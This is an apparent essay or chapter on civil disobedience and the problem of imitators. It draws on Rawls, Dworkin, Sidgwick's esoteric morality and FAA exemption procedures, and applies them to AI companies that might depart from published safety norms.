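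The coordination condition addresses a harm that the seven members of the Eisenhower commission left out of their imitation objection. They worried about copiers with worse reasons than the first protester's, but Rawls described harm that can arise when every copier's reasons are just as good, because there are too many copiers. Judge Higginbotham pointed out that Rosa Parks's followers had reasons as strong as hers. That wouldn't answer Rawls's worry, although in Montgomery the extra protest did far more good than harm.

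Coordination is a weak safeguard against careless actors. It excludes a group that has a good case but won't consider the others, and that group is unlikely to join the alliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there may be no time to coordinate or other groups may refuse, and it doubts that their refusal should count against a protester who was willing. A reckless group might even welcome the others' restraint, since it would face less competition for public attention.

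### What a penalty can screen out

Accepting the penalty is the most promising condition because meeting it requires a sacrifice. Lai (2021), in *Civil Disobedience, Costly Signals, and Leveraging Injustice*, compares it with signals that animals send. A gazelle that spots a cheetah may jump high into the air, which wastes time. Only a fast gazelle can lose that time and still escape, so the jump is good evidence of speed. Similarly, a protester who goes to jail shows a seriousness that signing a petition doesn't. Lai is explaining why the public listens to such protesters, but the same reasoning suggests that people with weaker motives will stay at home.

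A penalty deters careless actors without deterring careful ones only if it falls within a certain range. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a careful actor thinks an act of disobedience is worth 10 and a careless actor would gain 4 from it. Each disobeys if the value is greater than the penalty. With a penalty of 6, the careful actor comes out 4 ahead and the careless one 2 behind, so only the careful actor disobeys. Any penalty between 4 and 10 has the same effect.

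Now suppose that the careless actor stands to gain 50. The table shows what each actor has left after paying.

| Penalty | Careful actor, act worth 10 | Careless actor gaining 4 | Careless actor gaining 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +8 | +2 | +48 |
| 6 | +4 | −2 | +44 |
| 20 | −10 | −16 | +30 |
| 60 | −50 | −56 | −10 |

If a careless actor gains 50 from breaking a norm and a careful actor gains less than 20, a penalty of 20 deters only the careful actor, because the careless one still profits by 30. Any penalty large enough to deter the careless actor would deter the careful one too. Penalties therefore screen out careless actors only if the act is worth more to careful ones. That is plausible for a march against segregation, which earned nobody money, but much less plausible when breaking the norm is profitable.

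The penalty must also be likely. If a careless actor can break the rule secretly and escape punishment half the time, a penalty of 6 averages only 3, and an actor who gains 4 will go ahead. Publicity and fair notice make punishment almost certain for anyone who follows them, so a copier who ignores them faces a lower expected penalty.

Courts can weaken the screen by being lenient. In Taiwan, the High Court acquitted the leaders of the Sunflower Movement, a mass protest in 2014, ruling that their actions were justified civil disobedience. Lai agrees that punishing justified disobedience is unjust, but argues that if such acquittals became the rule, protesters would no longer face the punishment that makes people take them seriously. For copying, the danger is that courts might also excuse careless people. A court that acquitted only people with good reasons would itself separate them from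 careless copiers, who would still face the full penalty. But if it mistakenly excused half of the careless ones, their average penalty would again fall from 6 to 3.

David Lefkowitz offers a compromise in *In Defense of Penalizing (but not Punishing) Civil Disobedience*. He thinks citizens of a legitimate state have a moral right to civil disobedience, so the state may penalize them for it but not punish them. As Lai quotes him, a fine should be high enough to be "a genuine sacrifice" but not so high that it discourages almost all protest. In the illustration, that means a fine between 4 and 10.

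Lai doubts that fines would work. A fixed fine hardly troubles the rich. Lefkowitz suggests charging a percentage of income or wealth, but a rich sponsor could still pay other people's fines or even hire people to disobey. The public may also come to see the fine as a fee for disobeying. Lai argues that prison is a more even penalty, because rich and poor value their freedom about equally and nobody can reimburse a person for losing it. But a company can't go to prison, and the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 may be small compared with what the company would earn by releasing a model early.

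Even a well-chosen penalty tests only how much an actor wants to go ahead. A penalty of 6 will not deter a fanatic who values a terrible act at 10 or 1,000, but it will deter someone with excellent reasons and modest courage who values the act at 5. A company that underestimates the danger of its model will sincerely think the release is worth a large fine. The penalty therefore excludes half-hearted and opportunistic actors but does not prevent sincere error, which was the main worry about actors that overrate their own care.

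### Conditions that an actor applies to itself

The conditions that would exclude sincere but mistaken people concern the quality of their reasons, and these conditions are the hardest for anyone else to check. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes list George Wallace, who as governor of Alabama blocked a school door to protest against integration, among their examples of civil disobedience, alongside Rosa Parks and King. Wallace was acting in public, and someone protesting as he did can also give notice and avoid hurting anyone. To exclude him, Rawls has to say that integration wasn't a clear injustice to white Alabamians. That is true, but Wallace and his supporters would have denied it.

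People can disagree about whether protesters have tried legal means first, though this condition sounds more objective. The Supreme Court justices who heard the Birmingham case disagreed about what the ministers should have tried before they marched. King complained that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". Nobody can meet a condition that requires every possible appeal. If it requires only a reasonable belief that more appeals would be useless, the protester decides when it has been met, and an impatient protester will decide early.

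Rawls knew that his account left the decision to individuals, and wrote that "all are to decide, everyone taking counsel with himself". He denied that this lets people do as they please, because they must apply the political principles behind the constitution and remain accountable for what they do. He compared them to scientists, who reach a good deal of agreement without a final authority. He wrote that there is no danger of anarchy so long as citizens' ideas of justice agree well enough and people respect the conditions. This is close to circular as an answer to the imitation objection, which is about people who won't respect the conditions or who wrongly think they have. The comparison with science also makes political agreement look easier than it is, because scientists can often settle a dispute with an experiment, and most of them don't face jail or stand to make a fortune depending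 on the answer.

An actor can even decide that none of the conditions apply to it. Robert Jubb argues in *Disaggregating Political Authority* (2019) that many critics misread Rawls, whose conditions apply only in a nearly just society. By Rawls's own standards, few present-day countries qualify, and the United States under segregation did not. In less just societies, Rawls's theory sets no comparable limits on peaceful lawbreaking against injustice. If Jubb is right, someone can avoid the conditions just by concluding that their society isn't nearly just, and people who feel wronged reach that conclusion easily.

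Jubb also identifies a purpose that the conditions may serve better, which is to reassure citizens that others are doing their part. Rawls feared that citizens would lose this assurance if every group that lost a vote could resort to disobedience. A breach that visibly follows strict rules is less alarming to people who obey the law. So even if the conditions don't stop any determined copiers, they might limit imitation among the law-abiding majority, who would otherwise take the breach as a sign that the rules no longer mattered.

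### Are the conditions too strict?

The philosophers Kimberley Brownlee and Candice Delmas object that some of the traditional conditions on disobedience are too strict and exclude people who act well.

In *Expert Report*, an opinion for a Canadian court trying two climate activists, Brownlee (2023) argues that three of Rawls's requirements do not belong in the definition of civil disobedience. She argues that giving notice is often self-defeating because the authorities can then stop the protest, although she would still expect protesters to warn emergency services whose work they might disrupt. Violence is a poor dividing line, since a peaceful strike by ambulance workers can do more harm than minor damage to property. Requiring fidelity to the legal system would exclude Gandhi, who wanted to end British rule rather than improve it.

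Brownlee's conditions for morally justified climate activism are a just cause, last resort and parsimony, which means roughly using no more disruption than the purpose needs. She also keeps nonviolence as a broad condition of defensible protest, and fidelity to law as a condition within a working liberal democracy. Her most important change for copying is to drop the requirement of advance notice. That requirement would have stopped bad copiers only by giving the police a chance to stop everyone, so it never separated good reasons from bad ones. Dropping it weakens the screening argument less than it seems to, provided that people still take responsibility afterwards.

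Another of her proposals, a legal excuse for people who act from deep and sincere conviction, would lead to more copying. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, which she wrote with Delmas, these people would still face arrest and trial but could cite their reasons for believing they were justified. A sincere person who was wrong could presumably use the same excuse. This may be fair to the individual, but it lowers the expected penalty for the same copiers who are already hard to exclude with a penalty.

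Delmas goes further and defends some disobedience that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive, which she calls uncivil. Philosophers usually base the duty to obey the law on justice, fairness or the duty to rescue people in danger. She argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that the same grounds can produce a duty to resist serious injustice, sometimes by uncivil means. She counts government leaks among uncivil acts. The encyclopedia article also describes a wider complaint, which she shares, that the standard account distorts history and deters resistance. Critics of Black Lives Matter, for instance, condemn it for falling short of a tidied version of the civil rights movement.

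If strict conditions also deter justified resistance, that loss counts against them. A condition that deters three harmful copiers and ten useful ones may leave everyone worse off. How much this matters depends on the norm. Delmas's case is persuasive for laws that oppress people, where more disobedience may be needed. It is less persuasive for a rule that keeps dangerous products off the market, because a mistaken exception could hurt many people. A mistaken refusal mostly wastes time and money, though delay can sometimes lead to deaths too.

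People may have a duty to answer for an act even if they have no duty to accept punishment for it. Piero Moraro argues that protesters have no reason to accept punishment as such but do have a duty to undergo prosecution, since the state calls them to answer on the public's behalf. Weltman, in *Must I Accept Prosecution for Civil Disobedience?*, thinks that they needn't attend the trial if they answer adequately in some other way. An explanation from a safe distance may satisfy that duty, but it would deter far fewer copiers than five days in a Birmingham jail because it is much easier to bear.

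### Taking the act and leaving the conditions

Protest leaders have often wanted imitators. In 1930 Gandhi walked 240 miles to the sea with thousands of followers to collect salt in breach of British law, and Brownlee writes that millions of Indians did the same. His success depended on widespread copying, so he was not trying to keep it rare. He and King needed imitators to adopt the discipline along with the act.

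Strict conditions don't always keep copying rare. In 2012 more than 200,000 people in Montreal joined demonstrations that broke new limits on public assembly. Brownlee describes them as broadly peaceful and counts them as Canada's largest display of civil disobedience, but adds that some protesters showed no self-restraint or principled commitment. Those protesters joined the same movement and broke the same law without meeting the conditions that she thinks made the disobedience defensible. Her account doesn't show whether they would have stayed at home without the example of the others.

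People with different aims can use the same methods. In an interview with the Prindle Institute, Delmas mentioned people who had openly refused to wear masks or had held illegal religious services during the coronavirus pandemic. They could have appealed to Rawls's standard by saying that the state was denying them freedom of worship. Their example shows that we can tell little about whether a cause is good from the outward form of civil disobedience. It doesn't make them imitators of King, and people defied public health rules long before him.

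An imitator can skip the negotiations, the workshops and the fair notice, but not a penalty that the authorities impose on everyone who breaks the rule, whatever their reasons. The first actor can help keep that penalty in place by accepting it, because a court that has jailed a sympathetic minister will find it easier to jail the next lawbreaker, who may be much less sympathetic.

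## The reply that copying is unlikely, or is the copier's fault

Strict conditions would matter less if justified breaches rarely spread, or if only the copiers were to blame for copying them badly. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that tolerating disobedience makes it spread. Martin Luther King's comparison of protesters with a robbed man is a natural starting point for the claim about blame. Evidence about behaviour could show that Dworkin was wrong, but it couldn't settle who is to blame.

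### Dworkin's demand for evidence

During the Vietnam War, American conservatives argued that the government had to prosecute men who refused the draft on grounds of conscience, because tolerating them would weaken respect for the law. Dworkin replied in "Taking Rights Seriously" (The New York Review of Books, 1970) that he knew of no genuine evidence that tolerating some disobedience, out of respect for the protesters' moral position, would produce more of it, let alone more crime in general. He thought the opposite view rested on vague and unproved assumptions about how ordinary crimes spread. He found it at least as plausible that tolerance would increase respect for officials and for most of their laws.

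Dworkin also accused these conservatives of confusing what may happen with what will happen. He borrowed Judge Learned Hand's rule that one must discount the gravity of an evil by its likelihood. Suppose a collapse of public order would do 10,000 units of harm. If tolerating a few hundred draft resisters has a one in 100,000 chance of causing it, the expected harm is 0.1 units. If the chance is one in 100, the expected harm is 100 units. Someone who says only that collapse may follow gives no reason to prefer the larger figure.

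Dworkin had no proof that tolerance was safe either, and he was writing before most of the experiments on whether people copy a visible breach. He needed little proof because he was defending rights. He argued that a small public benefit can't justify enforcing a law that wrongly invades someone's rights, so the government would have to show that tolerance threatened the community with great harm. He conceded that if the only question were whether strict enforcement would leave the community slightly better off, officials might reasonably decide that it would. A company that wants to release a dangerous AI model without adequate filters has no comparable right, so the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits applies, and even a modest risk of imitation counts.

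Dworkin was also advising governments on whether to punish a breach, and he gave different advice to people considering one. He noted that people can have a right to gamble and still be wrong to spend their money that way. Similarly, someone who has a right to break a law must still ask whether doing so is right, and must consider "the various consequences his acts will have". If there were good evidence that others would copy a protester, Dworkin would have required the protester to take it into account.

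In The New Yorker's *Reflections* (1970), the philosopher Hannah Arendt pointed to another possible cause of rising crime. She wrote that the police had for years been unable to enforce the laws against drug dealing, mugging and burglary, and that the odds were better than nine to one that such offenders would never be detected. If so, criminals had a reason to break the law that was unrelated to civil rights marches. But Arendt also thought that in permissive conditions people commit crimes they would otherwise never have seriously considered. Her explanation therefore does more to clear protesters who go to jail of blame for rising crime than to show that officials can safely excuse protesters.

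### When the fear of contagion is well founded

Chong-Ming Lim's *Civil Disobedience and State Anxiety* (2026) proposes a way of judging whether a government's fear of disobedience is reasonable. It doesn't claim that disobedience never spreads. The fear is "substantiated" to the extent that the evidence shows both that disobedience will spread and that institutions are fragile, and otherwise "specious". If the institutions aren't worth protecting, the fear is "trivial", even if the forecast is accurate. Officials in Alabama might have been right that sit-ins would spread and bring down segregation, but that gave nobody a good reason to stop the sit-ins.

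Lim wants people to judge each case on the evidence about the act and the institution, whatever officials' motives may be. People can copy an act only if they hear about it and understand what it was for. Often they don't, because newspapers mention a protest only briefly or officials describe the protesters as thugs. An act that belongs to a wider movement is more likely to spread than an isolated one. Whether an act leads to other kinds of lawbreaking depends on different things, such as how heavily the police guard the area. A tactic can spread from one university to another without causing other crimes, while a racist riot in a mostly tolerant society might lead to serious disorder even though few people want to imitate it.

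Lim also thinks most institutions can survive a good deal of disobedience. People get used to treating an institution's rules as reasons for acting and to criticising anyone who breaks them, and this support doesn't vanish when a few hundred people block a road. The Eisenhower commission itself acknowledged that political and social organisations naturally resist change, though Lim thinks it missed the significance of this.

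Lim then criticises Rawls for requiring groups with good cases to coordinate their protests. Rawls feared serious disorder if they didn't, but he also described the protesters as peaceful people trying to persuade their fellow citizens, so they would have good reason to avoid it. He placed them in a society whose members strongly support its institutions. The protesters turn to disobedience only after legal appeals have failed to move the majority, which suggests the institutions are hard to change, not close to collapse. Lim adds that even if mass disobedience would be dangerous, that is a reason to restrict a single act only if single acts tend to lead to mass disobedience. Rawls gave no reason to expect that, and a majority that has ignored legal appeals seems unlikely to join in.

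This last point is less convincing than the others, because nobody expected the apathetic majority to copy the protesters. The likely copiers are other minorities with their own grievances, who may be paying close attention. Rawls's worry also doesn't depend on copying, since many groups with good cases might act in the same year without following one another.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz observed that protesters usually break the law to attract attention, and that this can lead others to think of disobedience as a means to whatever change they consider justified. The encyclopedia replies that one can doubt whether this happens, and whether it would be bad if it did. The second doubt makes sense for protest, since some of the changes others seek will be good, but it is less reassuring when the norm keeps companies from releasing dangerous products.

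### King and the robbed man

The clergymen who criticised the Birmingham protests said the protests, though peaceful, should be condemned because they led to violence. King compared this to condemning a robbed man because his money had led to the robbery, and wrote that "society must protect the robbed and punish the robber." He also compared it to condemning Socrates because his questions had led the people of Athens to make him drink hemlock. Federal courts, he wrote, had consistently held it wrong to urge people to stop seeking their constitutional rights because the attempt might provoke violence.

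King was thinking of opponents who attacked the marchers and didn't discuss people who might copy them, but his argument can be extended to copiers. If the managers of a careless company watch a more careful rival release a model and then release a worse one, they have made their own choice. They could have waited for better filters, so the blame for the harm is theirs. Similarly, in law, a later person's free and deliberate act sometimes breaks the chain of causation between an earlier act and the harm.

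The comparison fits copying less well than it fits violence. The robbed man broke no rule and gave the robber no argument for robbery. An actor that deviates openly breaks a rule and publishes its reasons to convince people, so it should expect to convince some of them. Suppose a doctor skips a required safety check to save a dying patient and then explains why to her colleagues. If one of them later skips the check because he is in a hurry, he is to blame. But she may share the blame if she knew he was looking for an excuse and described her case loosely enough to give him one.

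Even if the copier deserves all the blame, the risk of being copied still matters to the first actor's decision. A woman who leaves her front door unlocked isn't guilty of the burglary that follows, but the risk of burglary was a good reason to lock it. In the earlier illustration, a release does 10 units of good but leads other companies to do 15 units of extra harm. Those companies may act freely and inexcusably, but blaming them doesn't make the harm any smaller. A developer that ignores this harm when deciding whether to release treats the victims' safety as irrelevant merely because somebody else will injure them.

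Some people believe they are especially responsible for what they do themselves, and so give less weight to harm that comes about through other people's choices. They can still give such harm some weight. In the example, the release is worthwhile only if harm done by others counts for less than two-thirds as much as harm the developer does itself. At half weight the 15 units count as 7.5 and the release goes ahead, but at four-fifths they count as 12 and it does not. King's comparison doesn't help to choose between these weights.

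The courts King mentioned had a good reason not to let foreseeable violence decide the matter. If marchers had to stay at home whenever their opponents would respond violently, the opponents could stop any march by threatening violence, which American lawyers call a heckler's veto. Copying creates a milder version of this problem, because careful actors lose options when others are careless. But a careless company doesn't copy a release in order to prevent it, so a developer that holds back isn't giving in to a threat. The developer would also lose only some months of revenue, and its users would wait for a better product, which is a much smaller sacrifice than the marchers' constitutional rights. It seems reasonable to count foreseeable copying in full against the developer while refusing to let threats of violence stop a march.

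### "What if everyone did that?"

Critics who ask "What if everyone did the same?" as a test of principle aren't predicting that anyone will copy the act, so neither evidence about how likely copying is nor an argument about who is to blame answers them. In a 1916 essay, *On the Function of False Hypotheses in Ethics*, the British philosopher C. D. Broad asked why it should matter what would happen if everyone did the same when they plainly won't.

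Ewing, in *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?*, gives the example of a man who refuses to pay income tax because his share is too small to matter. The objection that he sets a bad example fails, since he could evade the tax in secret. Ewing answers that nearly everyone could use the same excuse. If it were valid, hardly anybody ought to pay taxes, which is plainly false, so the excuse must be flawed.

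An excuse that only a few people could use doesn't face this problem. A man with ten children might deserve to pay less tax, and a voter with a temperature of 104 may stay in bed. Ewing deals in the same way with Immanuel Kant's claim that one may not lie even to a would-be murderer looking for his victim. The relevant question is what would happen if everyone lied to murderers to save a life, and that might not be disastrous, though it would be disastrous if everyone lied whenever it suited them.

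Richard Wasserstrom made a related criticism in *The Obligation to Obey the Law* (1963), arguing that although universal lawbreaking would be terrible, this doesn't show that every individual breach is wrong. Marcus Singer, who gave the argument its most detailed defence in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961), allowed for such cases by concluding that if the results of everyone doing something would be disastrous, nobody ought to do it "without an adequate justification". A critic who uses Singer's version against an open deviation therefore has to show that the stated reasons are inadequate.

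AskPhilosophers describes such questions as moves in a moral dialogue. The person challenged can either defend the general practice or reject the generalisation as the wrong one. An airport guard who wants to look inside a traveller's bag can agree that all airport guards may do so without agreeing that everybody may search anybody. *The true function of the generalization argument* goes further and denies that such questions are calculations of consequences. On its account, people ask them only of those who break the rules of an existing institution, and the questions work by showing how undesirable an institution that allowed such acts would be. If so, they will have less force where no rule is settled yet, as with some of the newer safety norms for AI.

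David Lyons concluded in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that if the description of an act includes everything that affects its results, asking what would happen if everyone did the same gives the same verdict as asking about the consequences of the single act. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* gives the example of Molly, who wants a candidate called Stephen to win an election but stays at home because her vote won't change the result. If all Stephen's supporters reasoned like this, he might lose. But the full description of Molly's act is "staying at home while enough other people vote". His supporters can't all do that at once, and if as many of them do it as can, Stephen still wins.

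The same test applies to an AI developer's claim that holding back alone would protect nobody. Before any company has released a dangerous model, each can make this claim about the others, and if they all act on it, they will release every dangerous model. At that stage the claim is as bad an excuse as the taxpayer's. If equally dangerous help is already freely available, a narrower description of the release may pass the test. But if Lyons is right, a complete description must also include how rivals will respond to the release, so a developer that relies on a narrow description to pass the test still has to forecast imitation.

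### Few companies, watching one another

The excuse that one act makes no difference is most plausible in a large group. If one of a country's 100 million taxpayers stops paying, the number who pay falls by a millionth of one percent, and probably no other taxpayer hears about it. Only twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. If one of them openly dropped a requirement that all twelve had kept, the share keeping it would fall by more than eight percentage points, and the other eleven could read the explanation the same day.

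The economist Roy Harrod observed that some acts do disproportionate harm when many people perform them. A million lies told within a limited place and time may destroy much more than a million times the confidence that one lie does. In a group of twelve companies, three or four breaches may be enough for the rest to stop expecting anyone to keep the norm, so each breach could matter a great deal.

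By Lim's criteria, copying is also more likely among AI developers than after most street protests. A developer publishes its own account of what it did, so its rivals don't have to rely on a hostile official or a short newspaper report. Those rivals employ specialists who understand the reasons and face similar decisions. Developers' safety frameworks also lack the support that protects a constitution, because they are only a few years old and haven't been part of people's upbringing as a country's institutions have.

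Dworkin's demand for evidence still applies, because rivals can watch a company closely without copying it, and some will already have decided what to do. But a leading developer can't assume its influence is negligible just because a single taxpayer's is. It knows which companies are likely to copy it and what they have publicly promised, so before it departs from a norm it can estimate how each will respond.

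## Two alternatives: deviating in secret, or asking an outside body for permission

A developer may conclude that breaking a safety norm would do good, but that its rivals would copy the breach and do more harm. It could break the norm without telling anyone, so that there is no example to copy. Or it could ask an outside body to decide whether the norm should apply in this case, so that anyone who wants to do the same has to ask as well.

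### Sidgwick's argument for secrecy

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took secrecy seriously. As a utilitarian, he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and he asked when a utilitarian may break a generally useful rule.

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick first discusses exceptions that are really more detailed rules. Suppose someone asks a man how he voted in a secret ballot, and he lies. Lies usually do harm by misleading people and reducing their trust in each other. But here misleading the questioner is useful, and if people stop believing answers to this question, the ballot becomes more secret. The same reasons hold for every voter, so a utilitarian should be glad if everyone copied him.

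Sidgwick found it harder to judge a person who breaks a rule, doesn't want others to break it, and still claims to be acting rightly because this one breach does more good than harm. He thought the claim could be sound, just as a bridge that might collapse under an army can carry a single traveller safely. A Kantian would reply that a right act must be one that everyone could do. Sidgwick answered that a person's principle may include the belief that few others will act the same way. If everybody chose celibacy, humanity would die out, but people don't condemn someone for staying celibate, because they aren't afraid that too many will follow.

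He then limited this defence by distinguishing celibacy from lying. Accepting celibacy doesn't weaken other people's desire to marry, and that desire keeps up the population. But people refrain from lying largely because they believe it is wrong. If everyone agreed that people may lie when they like, that belief would weaken and more people would lie. Exceptions are therefore safer when people follow a rule out of self-interest or natural inclination than when they follow it out of moral conviction. An AI developer guards its model's weights partly because they are valuable, and would probably keep guarding them if a rival openly relaxed its security. It may have less to gain from filters that stop strangers from using the model to build weapons. If it installs them mainly because it believes that a responsible developer should, a respected rival's exception could do more damage.

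Sidgwick concluded that when an act would set a dangerous example, it might be wrong if done publicly but right if hardly anyone learned of it. He admitted that ordinary moral opinion rejects this view, and thought the rejection useful because most people would apply the view badly. So although he published the view in a book, he wrote that it should itself stay fairly secret.

Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, defines a moral theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it.

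Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They give the example of a soldier who deserts, faces a mandatory life sentence and begs for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trustworthy people know what he did, so the general sends him to work behind the lines, orders him to say nothing and has the records destroyed. The army would fight less well if soldiers learned that fathers of young children could desert without punishment, but a secret pardon helps the family without doing that harm.

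Another of their examples shows how a public justification can do the damage. A country can defend itself only if its soldiers obey a simple rule to hold their positions until someone orders a retreat. When officers tried to teach an exception for hopeless battles, the soldiers thought every battle was hopeless. One soldier, who is much better at judging such things than the rest, correctly sees that his unit can't win and runs. A television crew asks why he left while his comrades stayed. If he explains his reasoning, he may ruin the rule for the whole army, so perhaps he ought to make something up.

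The examples work partly because Singer and de Lazari-Radek can stipulate that nobody finds out and that the person breaking the rule has judged correctly. They accept that their view implies a surgeon would be right to kill one patient if he could do it in perfect secrecy and save four others with the organs. But they add that real doctors can't count on perfect secrecy or on their own discipline, and that the more often doctors did this, the more likely people would be to find out. They think it is probably better to tell doctors, in private as well as in public, never to consider it.

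Secrecy also does nothing about competition, since a rival can lose customers to an early release without knowing that the release broke a norm.

### Who gets to keep the secret

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, the philosopher Bernard Williams objected to the kind of society that Sidgwick's argument requires. He called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Such a society divides people into a class that can responsibly handle the real reasons for the rules and a class that should follow the rules without thinking about those reasons. Williams thought Sidgwick had a "deluded idea" of what this elite would be like.

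De Lazari-Radek and Singer deny that this makes secrecy always wrong, but they accept much of the practical criticism. They imagine colonial administrators who discuss how to govern with one another and with the government at home, but never with the people they rule. These administrators tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best. Similarly, a company that decides on a secret exception hears only from its own staff, many of whom want the product to succeed, and no outside expert can tell it that its tests were poor. Actors that overrate their own care judge themselves badly even when others can see their reasoning, and secrecy is likely to make this worse.

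Sidgwick made a similar point about groups that keep private exceptions to ordinary morality. He wrote that when people examine such exceptions, they mostly find that the group relaxed the rule "for the convenience of individuals" and not for the good of the community. He expected that an enlightened utilitarian would usually enforce the ordinary rule on the group.

John Rawls raised a more general objection. He required moral principles to be public, which he thought followed naturally from treating morality as a kind of agreement, since people can't agree to terms they don't know. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that he is settling a real question by definition. Someone can sensibly ask whether an act is right if it would do the most good only while it stays secret, and saying that morality is public by nature doesn't answer that question.

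That is a fair reply to a definition, but a published safety framework gives people another reason to object to secret exceptions. The developer has told customers, governments and competitors what it will do, and a secret exception makes that statement false. Rawls's condition also concerns principles, so it needn't rule out every secret act. Voters can approve of undercover policing without knowing which officers are undercover. A developer could announce that it sometimes makes confidential exceptions and say who checks them. But its rivals could then adopt the same policy, perhaps without the checks.

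Anyone who openly defends secret exceptions also becomes harder to believe. Singer used to argue that well-off people should give away everything they can spare. After debating him, the economist Bryan Caplan noticed that Singer now asked for about 10% of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan called it "all but certain" that Singer was feigning moderation because it raised more money. Caplan is too confident, since Singer may have changed his emphasis for other reasons. But the paper on secrecy describes a case in which it would be right to ask the public for 10% while privately believing that people should give more. Singer could deny doing this, but someone who was doing it would deny it too. A developer known to approve of secret exceptions would have the same difficulty being believed whenever it published a reassuring safety report.

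### When a secret breach comes out

Brad Hooker, another critic of esoteric morality, points out in *Publicity in morality* that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong reasons to avoid it in most circumstances. One reason they give is that societies depend on trust, and people lose trust when they discover a deception.

A hidden breach that comes to light may set a worse example than an open one. Competitors learn that a respected company broke the rule and that it thought concealment was acceptable. Those that follow its example are likely to hide their breaches too, and then nobody can count or criticise the breaches or warn the people at risk. Sidgwick made part of this point. He thought it unwise to encourage people's natural tendency to hide their wrongdoing, because social disapproval can't restrain an act that nobody knows about. He added that concealment would usually damage a person's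 habit of telling the truth.

In the earlier illustration, an open release did 10 units of good and led other companies to do 15 units of extra harm. Suppose the harm rises to 25 units if the developer hides the fact that safeguards are missing and is later exposed. Ignoring competition, secrecy is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 40%, because 0.4 × 25 = 10. A company may be able to stay below that for a single breach, but if it hides ten breaches and each has a 10% chance of coming out, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

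A general who deviates in secret and tells only two trusted officers might keep the odds of discovery low. Secrecy is harder for an AI developer, because engineers run the tests, managers read the results, and outsiders try to break the model on the day it is released. Some AI developers have quietly dropped safety commitments anyway, and outside reviewers noticed.

### How an aviation exemption works

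American aviation law offers an alternative in which the decision stays public but the party that wants the exception doesn't make it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the safety rules for civil aviation, and anyone can ask it for an exemption, which is permission not to follow a particular rule. *General Rulemaking Procedures*, in the eCFR (an online edition of the regulations, current to July 2026), explains how to apply.

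A cargo airline that wants to install a new kind of fire extinguisher that the rules don't allow must file a petition 120 days before it needs the exemption. It must identify the exact rule, state how much relief it wants and why, and explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole. It must also explain why the exemption wouldn't reduce safety, or how its alternative would be at least as safe as the rule. The airline might be asking in order to save money, but that alone doesn't meet the public benefit or safety requirement.

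The FAA then publishes a summary in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, naming the airline and usually allowing 20 days for comments. Rival airlines, pilots' unions and makers of conventional extinguishers can object. The agency may skip this step if it finds good reason not to delay. When deciding whether to skip it, the FAA considers whether an approval would set a precedent and whether it has already granted identical relief to someone else.

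Next the FAA decides, tells the airline in writing and puts a copy of the decision in the public docket, a file that anyone can read online. If the answer is no, the airline has 60 days to ask again. It must then show that it has an important new fact and a reason for not mentioning it before, that the FAA made an important factual error, or that the FAA misread the law or its own precedents.

If the FAA grants the exemption, it normally attaches conditions, which in this case might include extra crew training and regular inspections. An exemption also has an end date, and the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking* tells holders to petition again if they want to extend it. So an airline that wants an extension has to defend its case again, when there may be evidence about how the extinguishers performed.

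### Why an unqualified applicant can't easily follow

An exemption covers only the applicant that received it. A second airline can copy every argument in the first one's petition, but it must still apply and have the FAA review its aircraft, crews and maintenance before it can use the new extinguisher. Under an open deviation, the borrowed arguments may be all that a copier needs.

The more important difference is who applies the test. In the earlier example with a 5% limit, one company went ahead because it estimated its risk at 4% when the true risk was 20%. Even a regulator that underestimated the risk by half would put it at 10% and refuse. The overcautious company, which estimated its risk at 8% when the true risk was 4%, could also benefit, because a regulator might find that it qualified. Both advantages depend on the regulator making its own estimate. If it relies on the applicant's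 tests, it may also arrive at 4% for the first company and approve the release.

An exemption also does less than an open breach to make the rule look optional. When a company spends months asking permission, onlookers can see that the rule still binds everyone who hasn't asked. This works only if the authorities punish companies that go ahead without permission, since otherwise only the careful ones will ask.

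The developer in the running example would struggle to get an exemption on these terms. Without adequate filters, it can't claim that its release would be as safe as following the rule. It could still argue that the exemption wouldn't reduce safety, because rivals' models already offer the same dangerous help. But a regulator could check the rivals' models and, if the claim was true, order the rivals to install filters. That would be better than allowing the release, but it takes authority over all the developers. The developer itself can only respond to what its rivals do, so releasing may look like its best option.

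### Precedents, capture and the lack of anyone to ask

People can still imitate a deviation that an outside body has approved, and the approval can make the example more useful to them. Kent Greenawalt worried that official approval of one breach would loosen people's restraint about similar ones, and a regulator's approvals are official and easy to search. An applicant for an FAA exemption can argue that the agency must treat it like the previous applicant. The agency may also skip public comment on a request that matches an earlier exemption, so later applicants can face less scrutiny than the first.

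In 2014, for example, the FAA began to exempt companies that wanted to fly small drones for commercial work such as filming. Thousands of other operators obtained similar exemptions, and in 2016 a general rule made most of these unnecessary. The first approvals encouraged more applications, but the later operators also had to accept conditions, and the agency gained experience before it changed the rule for everyone. This kind of copying does much less damage than thousands of operators each deciding that the old rule didn't apply to them. When a rule no longer fits, revising it, as the FAA did, is also usually better than making endless exceptions.

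Regulators can also come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. The FAA's procedures show how commercial pressure can enter even a careful system. When existing standards don't adequately cover a novel feature of an aircraft, the agency can write a special condition, an extra rule for that design. It normally asks for comments first, but it may wait until it publishes the final condition if asking earlier would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft, because it considers such a delay "contrary to the public interest". Its *Petition For Exemption Guide* also gives applicants advice to "increase the likelihood of your success". Clear instructions are good administration, and neither fact proves capture, but they do show that the agency hears most directly from people who want its approval. The public docket at least lets others see when the agency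 grants it.

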